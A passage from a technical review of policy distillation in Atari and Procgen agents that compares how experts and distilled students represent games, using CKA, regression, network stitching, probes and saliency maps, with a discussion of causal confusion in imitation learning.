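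Qi, Yin and Yang (2024), in *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, observed this kind of grouping in an imitation-trained policy. They first trained an expert by reinforcement learning on Lunar Lander, a landing game with four actions, giving it the lander's state as numbers. A student then learned from pictures of the expert's play to predict its actions. To measure the grouping, they compared the spread within two action classes, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_{c'}^2$, with the distance between the class means:

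$$\frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\lVert \mu_c - \mu_{c'}\rVert^2}$$

The average over all pairs of actions fell close to zero during training. The measured features were the output of the student's image encoder, which is followed by several nonlinear layers, so the grouping was not confined to the last layer. But Qi and colleagues did not compare the student's features with the expert's.

Reinforcement learning on Atari may not produce full collapse even when the objective concerns actions. In *Imitate Optimal Policy*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found full collapse in policy-gradient agents on a tiny grid where each of four actions was best equally often, and in a car-racing game, but not in Breakout or Pong. They attribute the difference to incomplete exploration and the unequal frequency of states and actions. For the two Atari games, they showed that the output vectors had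 not spread out evenly but left out the average embeddings for each action, so states with the same action could still have grouped to some extent. A distilled student has a steadier training target than these agents, but its states and actions are just as unbalanced.

Weight penalties also affect embeddings, at least when a student learns to predict numbers rather than choose among actions. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate simulated robots and drivers with a squared-error loss. The embeddings collapsed onto as many directions as there were target numbers (two for speed and steering angle). This happened with even a small weight penalty but not without one. Guillet and colleagues list no such penalty, which makes complete collapse less likely in their students but does not rule out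 grouping in the directions that affect the policy.

### Grouping by action with the wrong cues

An imitation loss should therefore group states more tightly by action, whether or not the student has discarded misleading cues. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compares the embedding of a value-based expert with that of a student trained on its actions. The assembly-line example shows that an embedding can group states tightly by action while the agent still relies on a misleading cue. Garcin and colleagues describe an inspector who has learned that three objects on the line mean level 1, and that in level 1 the triangle is defective. On the training levels, this inspector's embedding could still have exactly two points, and a linear classifier would predict the action from it perfectly. But on a new level with three objects, the inspector would reject a triangle that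 isn't defective.

Guillet and colleagues interpret their students' higher action separability more favourably, as a sign that the students are less likely to overfit. Some evidence suggests that grouping helps. Qi and colleagues trained an image encoder to group its features before teaching it to push objects from only 100 demonstrations, and its scores rose by roughly 10 to 35 percentage points. On a real robot, successes rose from 5 to 8 out of 10. However, the researchers grouped the features by the object's position relative to its target. They had chosen the right cue in advance, whereas a distilled student has only the expert's actions to learn from.

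The pendulum results fit this explanation, though weakly. Guillet and colleagues say that the student in the pendulum task imitated the experts' distribution of Q-values, so its objective may have been closer to theirs than in the visual games. This could explain why the two-expert student had no clear lead in action separability. The lead that came with more levels needs another explanation, such as variety.

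Changing the target while keeping the expert fixed would separate these causes. Lyle and colleagues did this on four Atari games, though they measured robustness instead of embeddings. They taught two students from the same trained Q-network. One learned all the Q-values by squared error, and the other learned to predict the chosen action. Both students changed their choices less often than the expert when the researchers added noise to the screen or blended two screens, and the student that copied actions was the most consistent. Learning from a finished network therefore improved robustness even when the target was still values. Measuring action separability in the same two students would show how much of the lead in the visual games comes from the choice of target.

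## Measuring similarity between two embeddings directly

Action separability tests each embedding for a single variable. A researcher can check more broadly whether a student represents the game as its expert does by showing both networks the same screens and comparing their whole embeddings. Several methods make this comparison, and they can give very different results for the same pair of networks.

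### Similarity matrices and CKA

Features with the same number in the two networks don't correspond, so comparing the vectors entry by entry is pointless. A similarity matrix avoids this problem because its rows and columns stand for states, not features. Halvagal and colleagues note that the approach comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain regions, individuals and species.

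Let $X$ be the table of the expert's embeddings, with one row per state, and $Y$ the student's table for the same states, both after subtracting each column's mean. With inner products as the measure of likeness, the similarity matrices are $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of these two matrices when one treats each as a single long list of numbers. It simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

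where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if one embedding is a rotated, mirrored or uniformly rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if no feature of one correlates with any feature of the other. The two networks may have different numbers of features. Stretching a single direction does change the score, unlike the canonical correlations of Nielsen and colleagues, which ignore any invertible linear map.

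### Four states and a missing variable

Suppose a simplified Breakout has four states, defined by two binary variables. The first is whether the ball is left or right of the paddle, which decides the action. The second is whether many or few bricks remain, which affects only the expected return. The expert's centred embeddings are $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the student keeps only the first coordinate.

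Here $X^\top X$ is four times the identity matrix, $Y^\top Y$ is 4, and $Y^\top X$ is $(4, 0)$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{16}{4\sqrt2\cdot 4} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.71$$

Regression gives a more informative answer. One fits the linear map $B$ that best predicts one embedding from the other and reports the share of variance it explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert X - YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

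The student's embedding predicts the ball coordinate perfectly and the brick coordinate not at all, so it explains half of the expert's variance. The expert's embedding explains all of the student's variance. The student's information is therefore a subset of the expert's, which a symmetric score like CKA cannot show. An action classifier also misses this difference because its accuracy is perfect on both embeddings.

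If the expert's brick coordinate is shrunk to ±0.1, CKA becomes $1/\sqrt{1+0.1^4}$, or 0.99995, although the student still has no information about the bricks. A coordinate with a tenth of the spread has a hundredth of the variance, and CKA squares the variances, so the coordinate counts for only a ten-thousandth as much. The table adds a student that keeps the brick variable but shrinks it.

| Expert | Student | CKA | Variance of expert explained by student | Variance of student explained by expert | Bricks readable from student |
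|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (±1, ±1) | (±1) | 0.71 | 50% | 100% | No |
| (±1, ±0.1) | (±1) | 0.99995 | 99% | 100% | No |
| (±1, ±1) | (±1, ±0.1) | 0.71 | 100% | 100% | Yes |

CKA gives nearly the same score to a student that lost the brick variable and one that kept it at low variance, whereas regression separates them clearly. If the variable already has low variance in the expert, regression misses the loss too, and only a classifier trained to read the bricks detects it. Variance is a poor guide to importance in a value-based expert, because its Q-values may vary far more with the overall value of the state than with the choice of action. The low-variance directions could therefore be the ones that determine the action.

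### Details spread over many directions

CKA can also miss a difference that is not small overall. *Knowledge Distillation Through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment* (Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two networks. The first places its inputs at two opposite points. The second does the same but also moves some of the inputs, each in its own direction. CKA does not distinguish the two networks.

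A numerical example, resembling an expert that has memorised its training screens, has 500 states and two actions, each correct in half of the states. The student's embedding is 1 or −1, depending on the action. The expert's embedding has the same feature plus a private one for each state, which is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. These private features account for half of the expert's variance, yet CKA is 0.999 because they mainly affect the 500 diagonal entries of the similarity matrix, which has 250,000 entries in total. Regression from the student's embedding to the expert's explains only about half of the expert's variance. If distillation filters out memorised details, as Guillet and colleagues suggest, the student could therefore receive a nearly perfect CKA score despite lacking those details.

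Bhattarai and colleagues recommend the Procrustes distance instead, which is the gap that remains after rotating one embedding to match the other as closely as possible. They prove that this distance is zero only when all the inner products agree. In the 500-state example, the squared gap is about half of the expert's total squared length, so the distance does detect the private features. For the faint brick coordinate, the squared gap is only 1 per cent of the total.

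They also prove that a perfect linear prediction of one embedding from the other guarantees the same geometry only if the map preserves lengths and angles. In the last row of the table, for example, each embedding predicts the other perfectly, but states that differ only in their bricks are much closer together in the student's embedding than in the expert's.

Like PLS, regression can fit noise when embeddings are wide. With 512 features and at most 513 states, a linear map can fit any target exactly. Even with 2,049 states, 512 random features explain about a quarter of the variance in the sample. The researcher has to test the map on states left out of the fit, preferably from separate episodes, because consecutive frames are nearly identical.

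### Stitching two agents together

Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *R3L*, stitched together PPO agents trained with different random seeds. They cut each network after the convolutional layers, joined the first part of one agent to the second part of another, and let the combined agent play without further training.

They compared ordinary agents with agents that use relative representations. Such an agent describes a state by its cosine similarity to a set of reference states, called anchors:

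$$z(s) = \bigl(\cos(x(s),x(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \cos(x(s),x(a_d))\bigr)$$

Here $x(s)$ is the output of the convolutional layers for state $s$, and $a_1,\dots,a_d$ are the anchors. Rotating all the vectors leaves $z$ unchanged, so two networks that arrange states alike give similar values of $z$ even if their raw features don't correspond. The later layers learn from $z$ throughout training. The anchors' vectors change as the network learns, so Ricciardi and colleagues smoothed them with a moving average.

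The table gives mean scores with standard deviations in brackets. CarRacing is a top-down driving game, and the other three are Atari games.

| Game | Ordinary agent, intact | Ordinary agents, stitched | Relative agent, intact | Relative agents, stitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 (0) | −21 (0) | 21 (0) | 0 (20) |
| Boxing | 95 (2) | −29 (10) | 95 (3) | 65 (39) |
| Breakout | 298 (63) | 8 (6) | 146 (60) | 71 (73) |
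| CarRacing | 829 (54) | 175 (304) | 832 (54) | 781 (108) |

In Pong, stitching together two agents that each win every point produces an agent that loses every point. This failure shows that their features are in different coordinates. It reveals little about what information they hold, because both must have represented the ball well enough to play perfectly. Stitching an expert and a student together directly would probably fail for the same reason, so a fair test needs either a trained map between them or relative representations.

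The relative agents' average of 0 in Pong is also misleading. Scores run from −21 to 21, so a standard deviation of 20 is nearly the largest possible. Most of the combinations must have won or lost by a wide margin, which means that only some pairs of networks worked together. Ricciardi and colleagues attribute the weaker Atari results to the precision those games require, because a small error loses the point, whereas a driver can correct a bad turn. The score of a stitched agent therefore depends on how much error the game tolerates, as well as on how similar the networks are.

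For the experts in the central study, a trained linear map could feed the student's 512 numbers into the expert's last layer. Comparing the stitched network's return distributions with the expert's own would be a stricter test than comparing game scores. In the four-state example, the stitched network could still choose the right action but could not predict how the return depends on the bricks, and the return distributions would show this. Stitching at the convolutional layer would be less informative, because feature regression has already trained the student to make the expert's features there predictable.

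### Probes for ball position and bricks

The tools so far measure how much two embeddings differ, but don't identify which game variables account for the difference. Probes can do this if someone supplies the true value of each variable. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) found these values for Atari games in the console's 128 bytes of memory (*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*). They used annotated program code to learn which bytes hold which variables, and built a tool that labels every frame automatically.

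Their benchmark covers 22 games, including all five Atari games in the central study except Carnival. Breakout has 35 labelled variables: the paddle's position, the ball's two coordinates, one display variable, and 31 others specific to the game, such as which bricks remain. Pong and VideoPinball have six each, and Space Invaders has seven. The benchmark doesn't cover the Procgen games, which have no console memory to read.

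Anand and colleagues probe a network by freezing its weights and training a linear classifier for each variable to predict its value from the embedding. Each classifier has 256 possible outputs, one for each value a byte can hold. They train on 35,000 frames and test on 10,000, with no frame appearing in both sets, and drop variables that hardly vary. They report the F1 score, which combines how often the classifier's predictions are correct with how many of the true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

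These scores should be compared with those of an untrained network, which can be high. On Breakout frames from random play, always guessing the most common value scores 0.17, a probe on an untrained convolutional network with random weights scores 0.51, and a network trained directly on the labels scores 0.94. Random filters evidently preserve a good deal of information about where things are, so an agent whose probes score 0.5 on these frames may have learned nothing about the variables. The baseline varies between games, and in Boxing the untrained network scores only 0.19. It may also differ for other network designs and for frames from skilled play, so a comparison of experts and students would need its own baseline measurements.

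Breakout would be a particularly direct test of the filtering that Guillet and colleagues propose. The next move depends mainly on the ball and the paddle, but the expert must also predict returns, which depend on the bricks. If distillation keeps only what the policy needs, probes for the ball should do equally well on both embeddings, while probes for the bricks should do worse on the student's. Averaging the probe scores over all variables would obscure this difference. A linear probe can miss information that is still in the embedding, and it can also recover information that the policy doesn't use.

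### The same screens for both networks

CKA matches each row of one table with the same-numbered row of the other, so both rows must come from the same screen. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) compared a PPO agent's embeddings of 1,024 screens from its Procgen training levels with its embeddings of 1,024 different screens from new levels. In FruitBot, a Procgen game outside the central study, CKA was 0.144. Shuffling the rows of one table lowered it to 0.023, so the original score looked like a real effect even though the matched rows came from different screens.

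A control with 512 screens showed that CKA had picked up how far into the episode each screen came, not whether the level was new. CKA was 0.259 between training screens and new-level screens from the same time steps, and 0.251 between two sets of training screens matched in the same way. Shuffling reduced both scores to about 0.04. Keshari rejected the measure as invalid.

A researcher comparing an expert and a student can easily make the mistake of pairing frames from separate games, such as the hundredth frame of each. The similarity score may then be well above chance without showing how either network represents a given screen. The researcher should instead save the frames and feed every one of them to both networks.

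Those frames should come from both the expert and the student, since the two may visit different states. Computing the score separately for each agent's states is safer than pooling them, because a large visible difference between the two sets could dominate both similarity matrices and raise the score. Pooling several Atari games, or Procgen levels with very different backgrounds, would cause the same problem. Another reason to score each Procgen level separately is that each of the 50 experts was trained on only one level, so its embeddings of the others may mean little.

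### Chance levels and ceilings

Keshari also gives the exact average of CKA over all ways of shuffling the rows of $n$ states:

$$\frac{\sqrt{PR_X\,PR_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad PR = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i \lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio, $PR$, is roughly the number of directions an embedding uses, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along its $i$-th principal direction. In the first four-state example, $PR$ is 2 for the expert and 1 for the student, so the CKA expected by chance is $\sqrt2/3$, or 0.47. Listing the possible splits gives the same average. Four states can be split into two equal halves in three ways, two of which give a CKA of 0.71 and one a CKA of 0, so a score of 0.71 is unremarkable with so few states.

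In FruitBot, the participation ratio was 22.6. With 1,024 screens, the formula gives a chance level of $22.6/1023 = 0.022$, close to the 0.023 that Keshari obtained as an average over three training seeds. The raw CKA of this network design was 3.4 times that of a second design, which scored 0.042. But the second design's participation ratio was only 7.4, so its chance level was also lower. Divided by their chance levels, the scores differed by a factor of only 1.14, and in one of the three seeds the order was reversed.

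Using more states lowers the chance level, which would be about 0.002 for the FruitBot network with 10,000 states. It doesn't remove the upper limit on CKA, which also depends on the number of directions. If the expert spreads its variance evenly over $m$ directions and the student over a smaller number $k$, CKA cannot exceed $\sqrt{k/m}$. With 20 and 5 directions, the limit is 0.5, even if the student's five are exact copies of five of the expert's. The pendulum students concentrated information about the action in fewer directions than their experts, so a low CKA between the agents in the visual games could partly reflect the same kind of concentration.

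Nearest-neighbour overlap has a simpler chance level. For each of $m$ states, one finds the $k$ nearest neighbours in each embedding and counts how many the two lists share. Unrelated embeddings share a fraction $k/(m-1)$ of their neighbours on average, whichever networks produced them (*From Plato to Aristotle*, 2026). With ten neighbours among 1,001 states, that is 1 per cent.

### Two experts as a baseline

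Two networks that have learned the same game will easily score above chance on similarity, so a more useful baseline is the similarity between two experts that differ only in their random seeds. If those experts are no more similar to each other than an expert is to its student, the gap between expert and student doesn't show that distillation changed anything. According to *From Plato to Aristotle*, the similarity between such agents can depend on the policies they reached, so the experts in this baseline should play about equally well and in a similar style.

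Guillet and colleagues may already have the networks needed for this comparison. They ran the Atari experiment ten times, and if each run had its own experts, as in Procgen, each game has 45 pairs of experts, 10 pairs of a student and its own expert, and 90 pairs of a student and an expert from another run. If a student's embedding is no more similar to its own expert's than to those of the other nine experts, the similarity comes from the game and the shared network design, not from imitating that particular expert.

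*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022), an older study of image classifiers, used a similar control. It compared the behaviour, not the embeddings, of students trained to imitate a teacher (the equivalent of the expert) and an independent student trained without one. One test used images altered just enough to make the teacher misclassify them. For one pair of network designs, these images also fooled the independent student in 44 per cent of cases and the distilled students in 48 to 52 per cent. Images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled both kinds of student about equally often, so distillation had passed on a weakness specific to the teacher.

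In another of their tests, a teacher trained on recoloured images gave the same answer before and after a colour change 92.5 per cent of the time. The figure was 71.3 per cent for the independent student and 82.1 per cent for a student trained on the teacher's output probabilities, although that student had never seen the recoloured images. Students of a teacher without the colour training did considerably worse. Imitating outputs can therefore partly transfer properties that the student was not explicitly trained to have.

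The transfer also depended on the networks' architectures. Images that fooled a transformer, which has no convolutional layers, fooled its convolutional student no more often than they fooled an independent one. The game-playing experts and students have the same convolutional layers, which should make transfer easier.

### High CKA in language models that behave differently

Recent work on language models provides the clearest evidence that high CKA does not imply similar behaviour. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies students that write their own answers and learn to match a teacher's probabilities for each next word or word fragment, a setup similar to that of a student-driven game agent.

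Zhao and colleagues trained a student with 4 billion parameters to write code by distilling from one of two teachers, either a copy of itself given further reinforcement learning or a model with 14 billion parameters. After 200 updates, the student had closed 77 per cent of the accuracy gap to the first teacher but only 13 per cent of the gap to the second. The researchers computed CKA between the student before and after distillation, and its lowest value in any layer was 0.998 with the first teacher and 0.985 with the second. By this measure, the student changed less when it improved by 7.7 percentage points than when it improved by 0.75.

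The successful teacher is an even clearer example. It was about ten percentage points more accurate than the untrained student, yet the CKA between them was at least 0.9993 in every layer. That score alone could suggest that the student had nothing left to copy. Zhao and colleagues did not compute CKA between the trained students and the larger teachers, so their results don't show whether distillation made those pairs more similar.

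Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-MOPD*, found a similar mismatch between CKA and performance when they compared a student, before any distillation, with three specialist models descended from the same original model. CKA between the student and the specialists, averaged over the first 25 of 28 layers, was between 0.987 and 0.992. Yet the logic specialist scored 52.8 on a set of puzzles where the student scored 24.6.

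CKA can also exaggerate a difference. The student's CKA score with larger models that had a separate training history fell to about 0.12 in the thirteenth layer. The score rose to between 0.43 and 0.45 when Fang and colleagues set the 1 per cent of features with the largest activations to zero, which was 15 features in the student and 36 in each larger model. A few very active features therefore accounted for much of the apparent difference.

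In the same experiments, Fang and colleagues directly measured how imitating outputs affects hidden layers. They first trained the student to match its specialists' activations in the last three layers, then gradually shifted to matching only their output probabilities. By the tenth update for each subject, the mismatch in activations was 30 to 39 per cent of its first recorded value. It kept falling after the activation loss ended, to between 13 and 19 per cent. Imitating outputs apparently kept making the hidden layers more similar, or at least did not undo the match. However, the student wrote new answers throughout, so the inputs used to measure the mismatch also changed.

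There is less reason to expect a game student to converge on its expert in this way. It starts from random weights, whereas Fang and colleagues' student descended from the same model as its specialists. Also, 18 actions constrain an embedding much less than a vocabulary of many thousands of words and word fragments.

### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to use CKA to compare an Atari expert with its own distilled student, and the closest studies do not stitch or probe such a pair either. Guillet and colleagues rely on plots, linear classifiers and saliency maps. Rusu and colleagues map the student's embedding but do not measure its similarity to the expert's. Ricciardi and colleagues stitched together only agents that had learned from rewards, and Anand and colleagues did not probe any distilled students.

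It is therefore still unknown whether the students in the central study represent the game as their experts do, although finding out would need little new training. Regressing each embedding on the other would show whether the student's is roughly a reduced version of the expert's, as the filtering explanation predicts, or also contains information that the expert's lacks. In Breakout, probes could then identify what the student had lost, but the result would need careful interpretation because the student also played worse than its expert. Pong is a cleaner case for checking the ball and paddles, since the student matched its expert's score, but it has no equivalent of Breakout's bricks, whose loss from the embedding would be easier to predict.

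## Which parts of the screen the student depends on

Saliency maps show how much each part of the screen affects a network's output. Guillet and colleagues used them for the eight visual games, instead of the input gradients they used for the pendulum task. The student's output depended on fewer pixels than the expert's in every game, although the difference in CoinRun was tiny.

### Blurring one patch at a time

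The method comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. It starts with a frame $I$ and a blurred copy of the whole frame, $A$. A mask $M$ equals 1 at one chosen pixel and fades smoothly to 0 around it. The mask blends the two pictures into one that is blurry only near that pixel:

$$I' = I\odot(1-M) + A\odot M$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two pictures pixel by pixel. The network then processes both versions, and the saliency of the chosen pixel is half the squared difference between the outputs:

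$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mathrm{net}(I) - \mathrm{net}(I')\rVert^2$$

Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain, so the output should change if the network uses the ball. Greydanus and colleagues blurred a patch at every fifth pixel across and down, or 256 patches for an 80-by-80 frame, and stretched the results to cover the full screen. They preferred blurring a patch to covering it with a grey square because the square's edges add new information that could change the output.

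Their agents produced both a policy and a value estimate, which had very different saliency maps. In Breakout, the policy depended mostly on the ball and paddle, while the value estimate depended on the upper left corner of the wall, where the agent digs its tunnel. Expert and student maps could differ for a similar reason. A pixel that changes only the expected return appears in the expert's map, but not in the map of a student whose outputs only compare actions. This would happen even if distillation filtered nothing out. Converting the expert's Q-values into action probabilities before measuring saliency would make the comparison fairer.

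### Pixel counts in the eight games

Guillet and colleagues reduced each map to a number by rescaling its values to run from 0 to 1, counting the pixels above 1/20, and averaging the count over a fixed set of game images. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Game | Expert | Student | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 239 (75) | 70 (34) | 71% |
| Pong | 148 (81) | 68 (50) | 54% |
| VideoPinball | 331 (246) | 173 (135) | 48% |
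| Carnival | 616 (278) | 84 (108) | 86% |
| SpaceInvaders | 2583 (772) | 1488 (784) | 42% |
| CoinRun | 1497 (203) | 1443 (193) | 4% |
| BigFish | 727 (128) | 460 (126) | 37% |
| Jumper | 2628 (276) | 2116 (54) | 19% |

Guillet and colleagues write that the students have far fewer important pixels in all the games, but in CoinRun the difference is only about a quarter of a standard deviation. In Breakout, Carnival, BigFish and Jumper, the gap is larger than the student's and expert's standard deviations combined. The students in Breakout and BigFish also played worse than their experts, so their lower counts might partly reflect cruder policies. Carnival and Jumper are better evidence because the students matched their experts' scores.

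The counts measure an area of the map, not the number of cues a network uses. Greydanus and colleagues' mask has a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the output changes in proportion to the blur, a cue one pixel wide has a saliency of $e^{-r^2/25}$ times the peak when the blur is centred $r$ pixels away. This stays above 1/20 out to 8.7 pixels, so that single pixel would add about 235 to the count. The students' counts in Breakout, Pong and Carnival are much lower. Guillet and colleagues may have used a narrower blur, or rescaled all the maps together so that some images added few pixels or none. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) describes this dependence on settings as a drawback of the method and proposes a way to tune them.

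### How rescaling can create a difference

Some rescaling is necessary because the two networks' outputs may be in different units, but this rescaling makes every pixel's value depend on the strongest pixel in the map. For example, if blurring a weak pixel has an effect of 4 and the strongest effect is 50, the weak pixel's rescaled value is $4/50 = 0.08$, above the threshold of 0.05. If the strongest effect rises to 100, the weak pixel's value falls to $4/100 = 0.04$ and it no longer counts, although blurring it still has an effect of 4.

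This could produce gaps as large as those in the table. For example, an expert's map might have 60 pixels at 50 and 180 at 4, which gives a count of 240. If the student's map has 60 pixels at 100 and the same 180 at 4, its count is 60. These counts are close to the ones for Breakout, but this student still depends on all 240 pixels. The measure squares the change in output, so the peak doubles when the strongest cue's effect on the output grows by only 41 per cent.

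A lower count means that the student's dependence is more concentrated on its strongest cues, but the student may still use the rest. Rescaling can also hide a difference, so CoinRun's nearly equal counts don't prove that the networks use the same pixels. Reporting the counts at several thresholds would help, as would blurring everything below the threshold at once and checking whether the chosen action changes.

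### Checking saliency by changing the game

The counts also don't show what the important pixels depict. The example maps that Guillet and colleagues published show only experts, so a reader cannot check whether the students' remaining pixels cover the ball, an enemy or the score. Even with a map, a reader can easily read too much into a bright spot. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that other researchers had based on saliency maps, and found that only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

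Atrey and colleagues tested three such claims with a version of the Atari games in which a researcher can change the game's state directly. Moving the bricks this way produces a normal screen, whereas a blur produces a picture that the game would never show.

In Breakout, the gap in the wall was highly salient, but its saliency depended on where it was. The saliency fell when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and rose when they shifted them to the right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not preserve the pattern either. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, as the high saliency suggested, the gap should have stayed salient wherever it was.

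The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course each time. The agent used the score, but the saliency map did not show how much changing the score would matter. The last claim tested was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlation between distance and saliency was never stronger than 0.07.

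Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't confirm them. The pixel counts only measure how sensitive the output is to blurring, so reporting them is a more modest claim than saying "the agent aims at tunnels". But Guillet and colleagues make the stronger claim that students rely on the visual features necessary for reproducing the expert's output. That claim would need the same kind of test, with the supposedly unnecessary features changed in the game.

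### Smaller students and pruned imitators

Two other studies support the idea that a student needs less than its expert, though neither compares which pixels the two depend on. In *Compression and Localization in Reinforcement Learning for ATARI Games*, Moniz, Patra and Garg (2019) distilled DQN experts with 1.68 million parameters into students with 43,100, less than 3 per cent as many. The students scored 20.8 against the experts' 20.9 in Pong, 1,325 against 1,388 in Space Invaders and 376 against 277 in Breakout, but only 5,602 against 8,520 in BeamRider. Much of this performance came from imitation, since the same small network trained on rewards scored only 952 in Space Invaders.

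The students' last convolutional layer responded to recognisable objects: the ball, paddle and remaining bricks in Breakout, and the submarine, fish and oxygen tank in Seaquest. However, Moniz and colleagues had designed the network to produce such feature maps. It passes on only the largest value in each map, so training pushes that value towards something useful. The paper includes no equivalent maps for the experts, so readers can't tell from the students' maps what distillation changed.

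The Breakout student's feature maps still responded to the bricks, which matter little for the next move, and in many cases feature maps responded strongly to the score. Both findings suggest that the student does not simply filter out irrelevant parts of the screen. Moniz and colleagues think the network treated a correlation as a cause, because the score changes whenever something important happens.

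In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) measured how many weights an agent can lose. They trained a network, removed the 20 per cent of weights closest to zero, reset the others to their starting values and trained again. Ten rounds of this leave about 11 per cent of the weights. On two simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, and four simulated robots, agents trained by imitation kept their full score at higher levels of pruning than agents trained on rewards. Vischer and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration and changing data in reinforcement learning.

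Pruning also removed irrelevant inputs, even without imitation. In a maze game, pruning a DQN agent trained on rewards removed its connections to the squares that a patrolling enemy could never reach. In a simplified Space Invaders, pruning kept only the information about bullets one step away from the player. A limit on the number of weights can evidently filter the input by itself. The Atari student in the central study came closest to such a limit, because it had to fit five games into one expert-sized network.

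### When an imitator learns the wrong cue

A student could also have a low pixel count because it relies on a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a few pixels, and the counting method would still rate it highly. Greydanus and colleagues built an extreme case by adding a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the expert's most probable action. One group of imitators trained with these hints, and a control group trained with random values in the same place. Both groups scored at least as well as humans, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. Saliency maps showed that the first group depended on the hints.

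Real games contain weaker versions of such hints. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive by copying a person, and its camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light strongly predicts braking, so the network may learn to brake only when the light is on. On the road, it then fails to brake for pedestrians. Researchers call this causal confusion, meaning that the imitator relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it.

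De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in Pong, Enduro and UpNDown by printing the expert's previous action on the screen as a small number. Experts often repeat an action for several frames, so the previous action is a good predictor of the next. In Pong, imitators trained with the number predicted the expert's actions on unseen recordings better than those trained on ordinary screens, but scored lower when they played.

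*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the test to 27 Atari games. It also introduces a remedy that hides every part of the picture that shows one randomly chosen kind of object, so that the imitator can't depend on any single cue. The last row of the table gives the average score on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human play.

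| Game | Plain imitator, ordinary screen | Plain imitator, action printed | Objects hidden in training, ordinary screen | Objects hidden in training, action printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.7 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| Enduro | 226 | 241 | 514 | 523 |
| Breakout | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Average of 27 games | 82.0 | 73.2 | 114.9 | 105.6 |

Printing the action lowered the plain imitator's score in 18 of the 27 games. But the remedy helped about as much on ordinary screens, which suggests that those already contain misleading cues. In Pong, one of them is the score. Imitators trained on normal screens played poorly whether or not the score was visible, while imitators trained with the score covered played well in both cases. (The very low Breakout scores are unsurprising, because these imitators received single frames, which don't show where the ball is going.)

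In Enduro, the plain imitator's last convolutional layer was active mainly around its own car and the scoreboard. The imitator trained with hidden objects also responded to the approaching cars, and scored more than twice as much. This does not fit well with the idea that a good student depends on fewer pixels. *GABRIL* (2025) guides the imitator more selectively, using recordings of where people look, and improves results further when combined with hiding objects.

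An imitator that receives several frames at once can recover the previous action without a printed number. For example, two frames of Pong show which way the paddle just moved. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the resulting tendency to repeat the last action the copycat problem. The students in the central study receive DQN's usual stack of four frames, so they could learn this shortcut too.

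### Why the student's own play helps

All these imitators learned from recordings of an expert, whereas Guillet and colleagues' student plays while the expert only labels the states. This makes the shortcut of copying the previous action much less useful. Suppose that up and down are equally often the right move, and that the expert repeats its previous action 90 per cent of the time. An imitator that copies the previous action is then right 90 per cent of the time on the expert's recordings. When it plays by itself, however, it repeats its first move forever, so if that move is up, its paddle sticks at the top of the screen.

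If the student generates the training data, the data includes those bad states. In them, the previous action is still up, but the expert's label is down whenever the ball is below the paddle. Copying the previous action is wrong there, so training pushes the student to rely on the ball's position, which predicts the label correctly whether the expert or the student is playing.

The drawback is that the expert has to label many more states. De Haan and colleagues found that this kind of training needed hundreds of labels on a simple control task and tens of thousands on a simulated hopping robot. That would be a lot of work for a human expert, but a trained network can label every frame automatically.

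Agreement with the expert may still be an imperfect guide. De Haan and colleagues trained a single policy that could work with any of the picture's features switched off, then searched for a set of features that left out the misleading ones. Choosing the set by game score worked well in Pong and UpNDown, but choosing it by agreement with the expert's labels didn't work on the Atari games. They attribute this to agreement being a poor substitute for the reward.

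The student's own play also can't expose a cue that is reliable no matter who is playing, such as a cloud that always hangs above the same pit in a CoinRun level. Only varied levels can expose such cues, and the Atari students had a single version of each game, so they are more likely than the Procgen students to have kept them. Covering the score in Pong and letting the student play would be a quick test of whether it depends on the score.

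## How students play on unseen levels and learn new games

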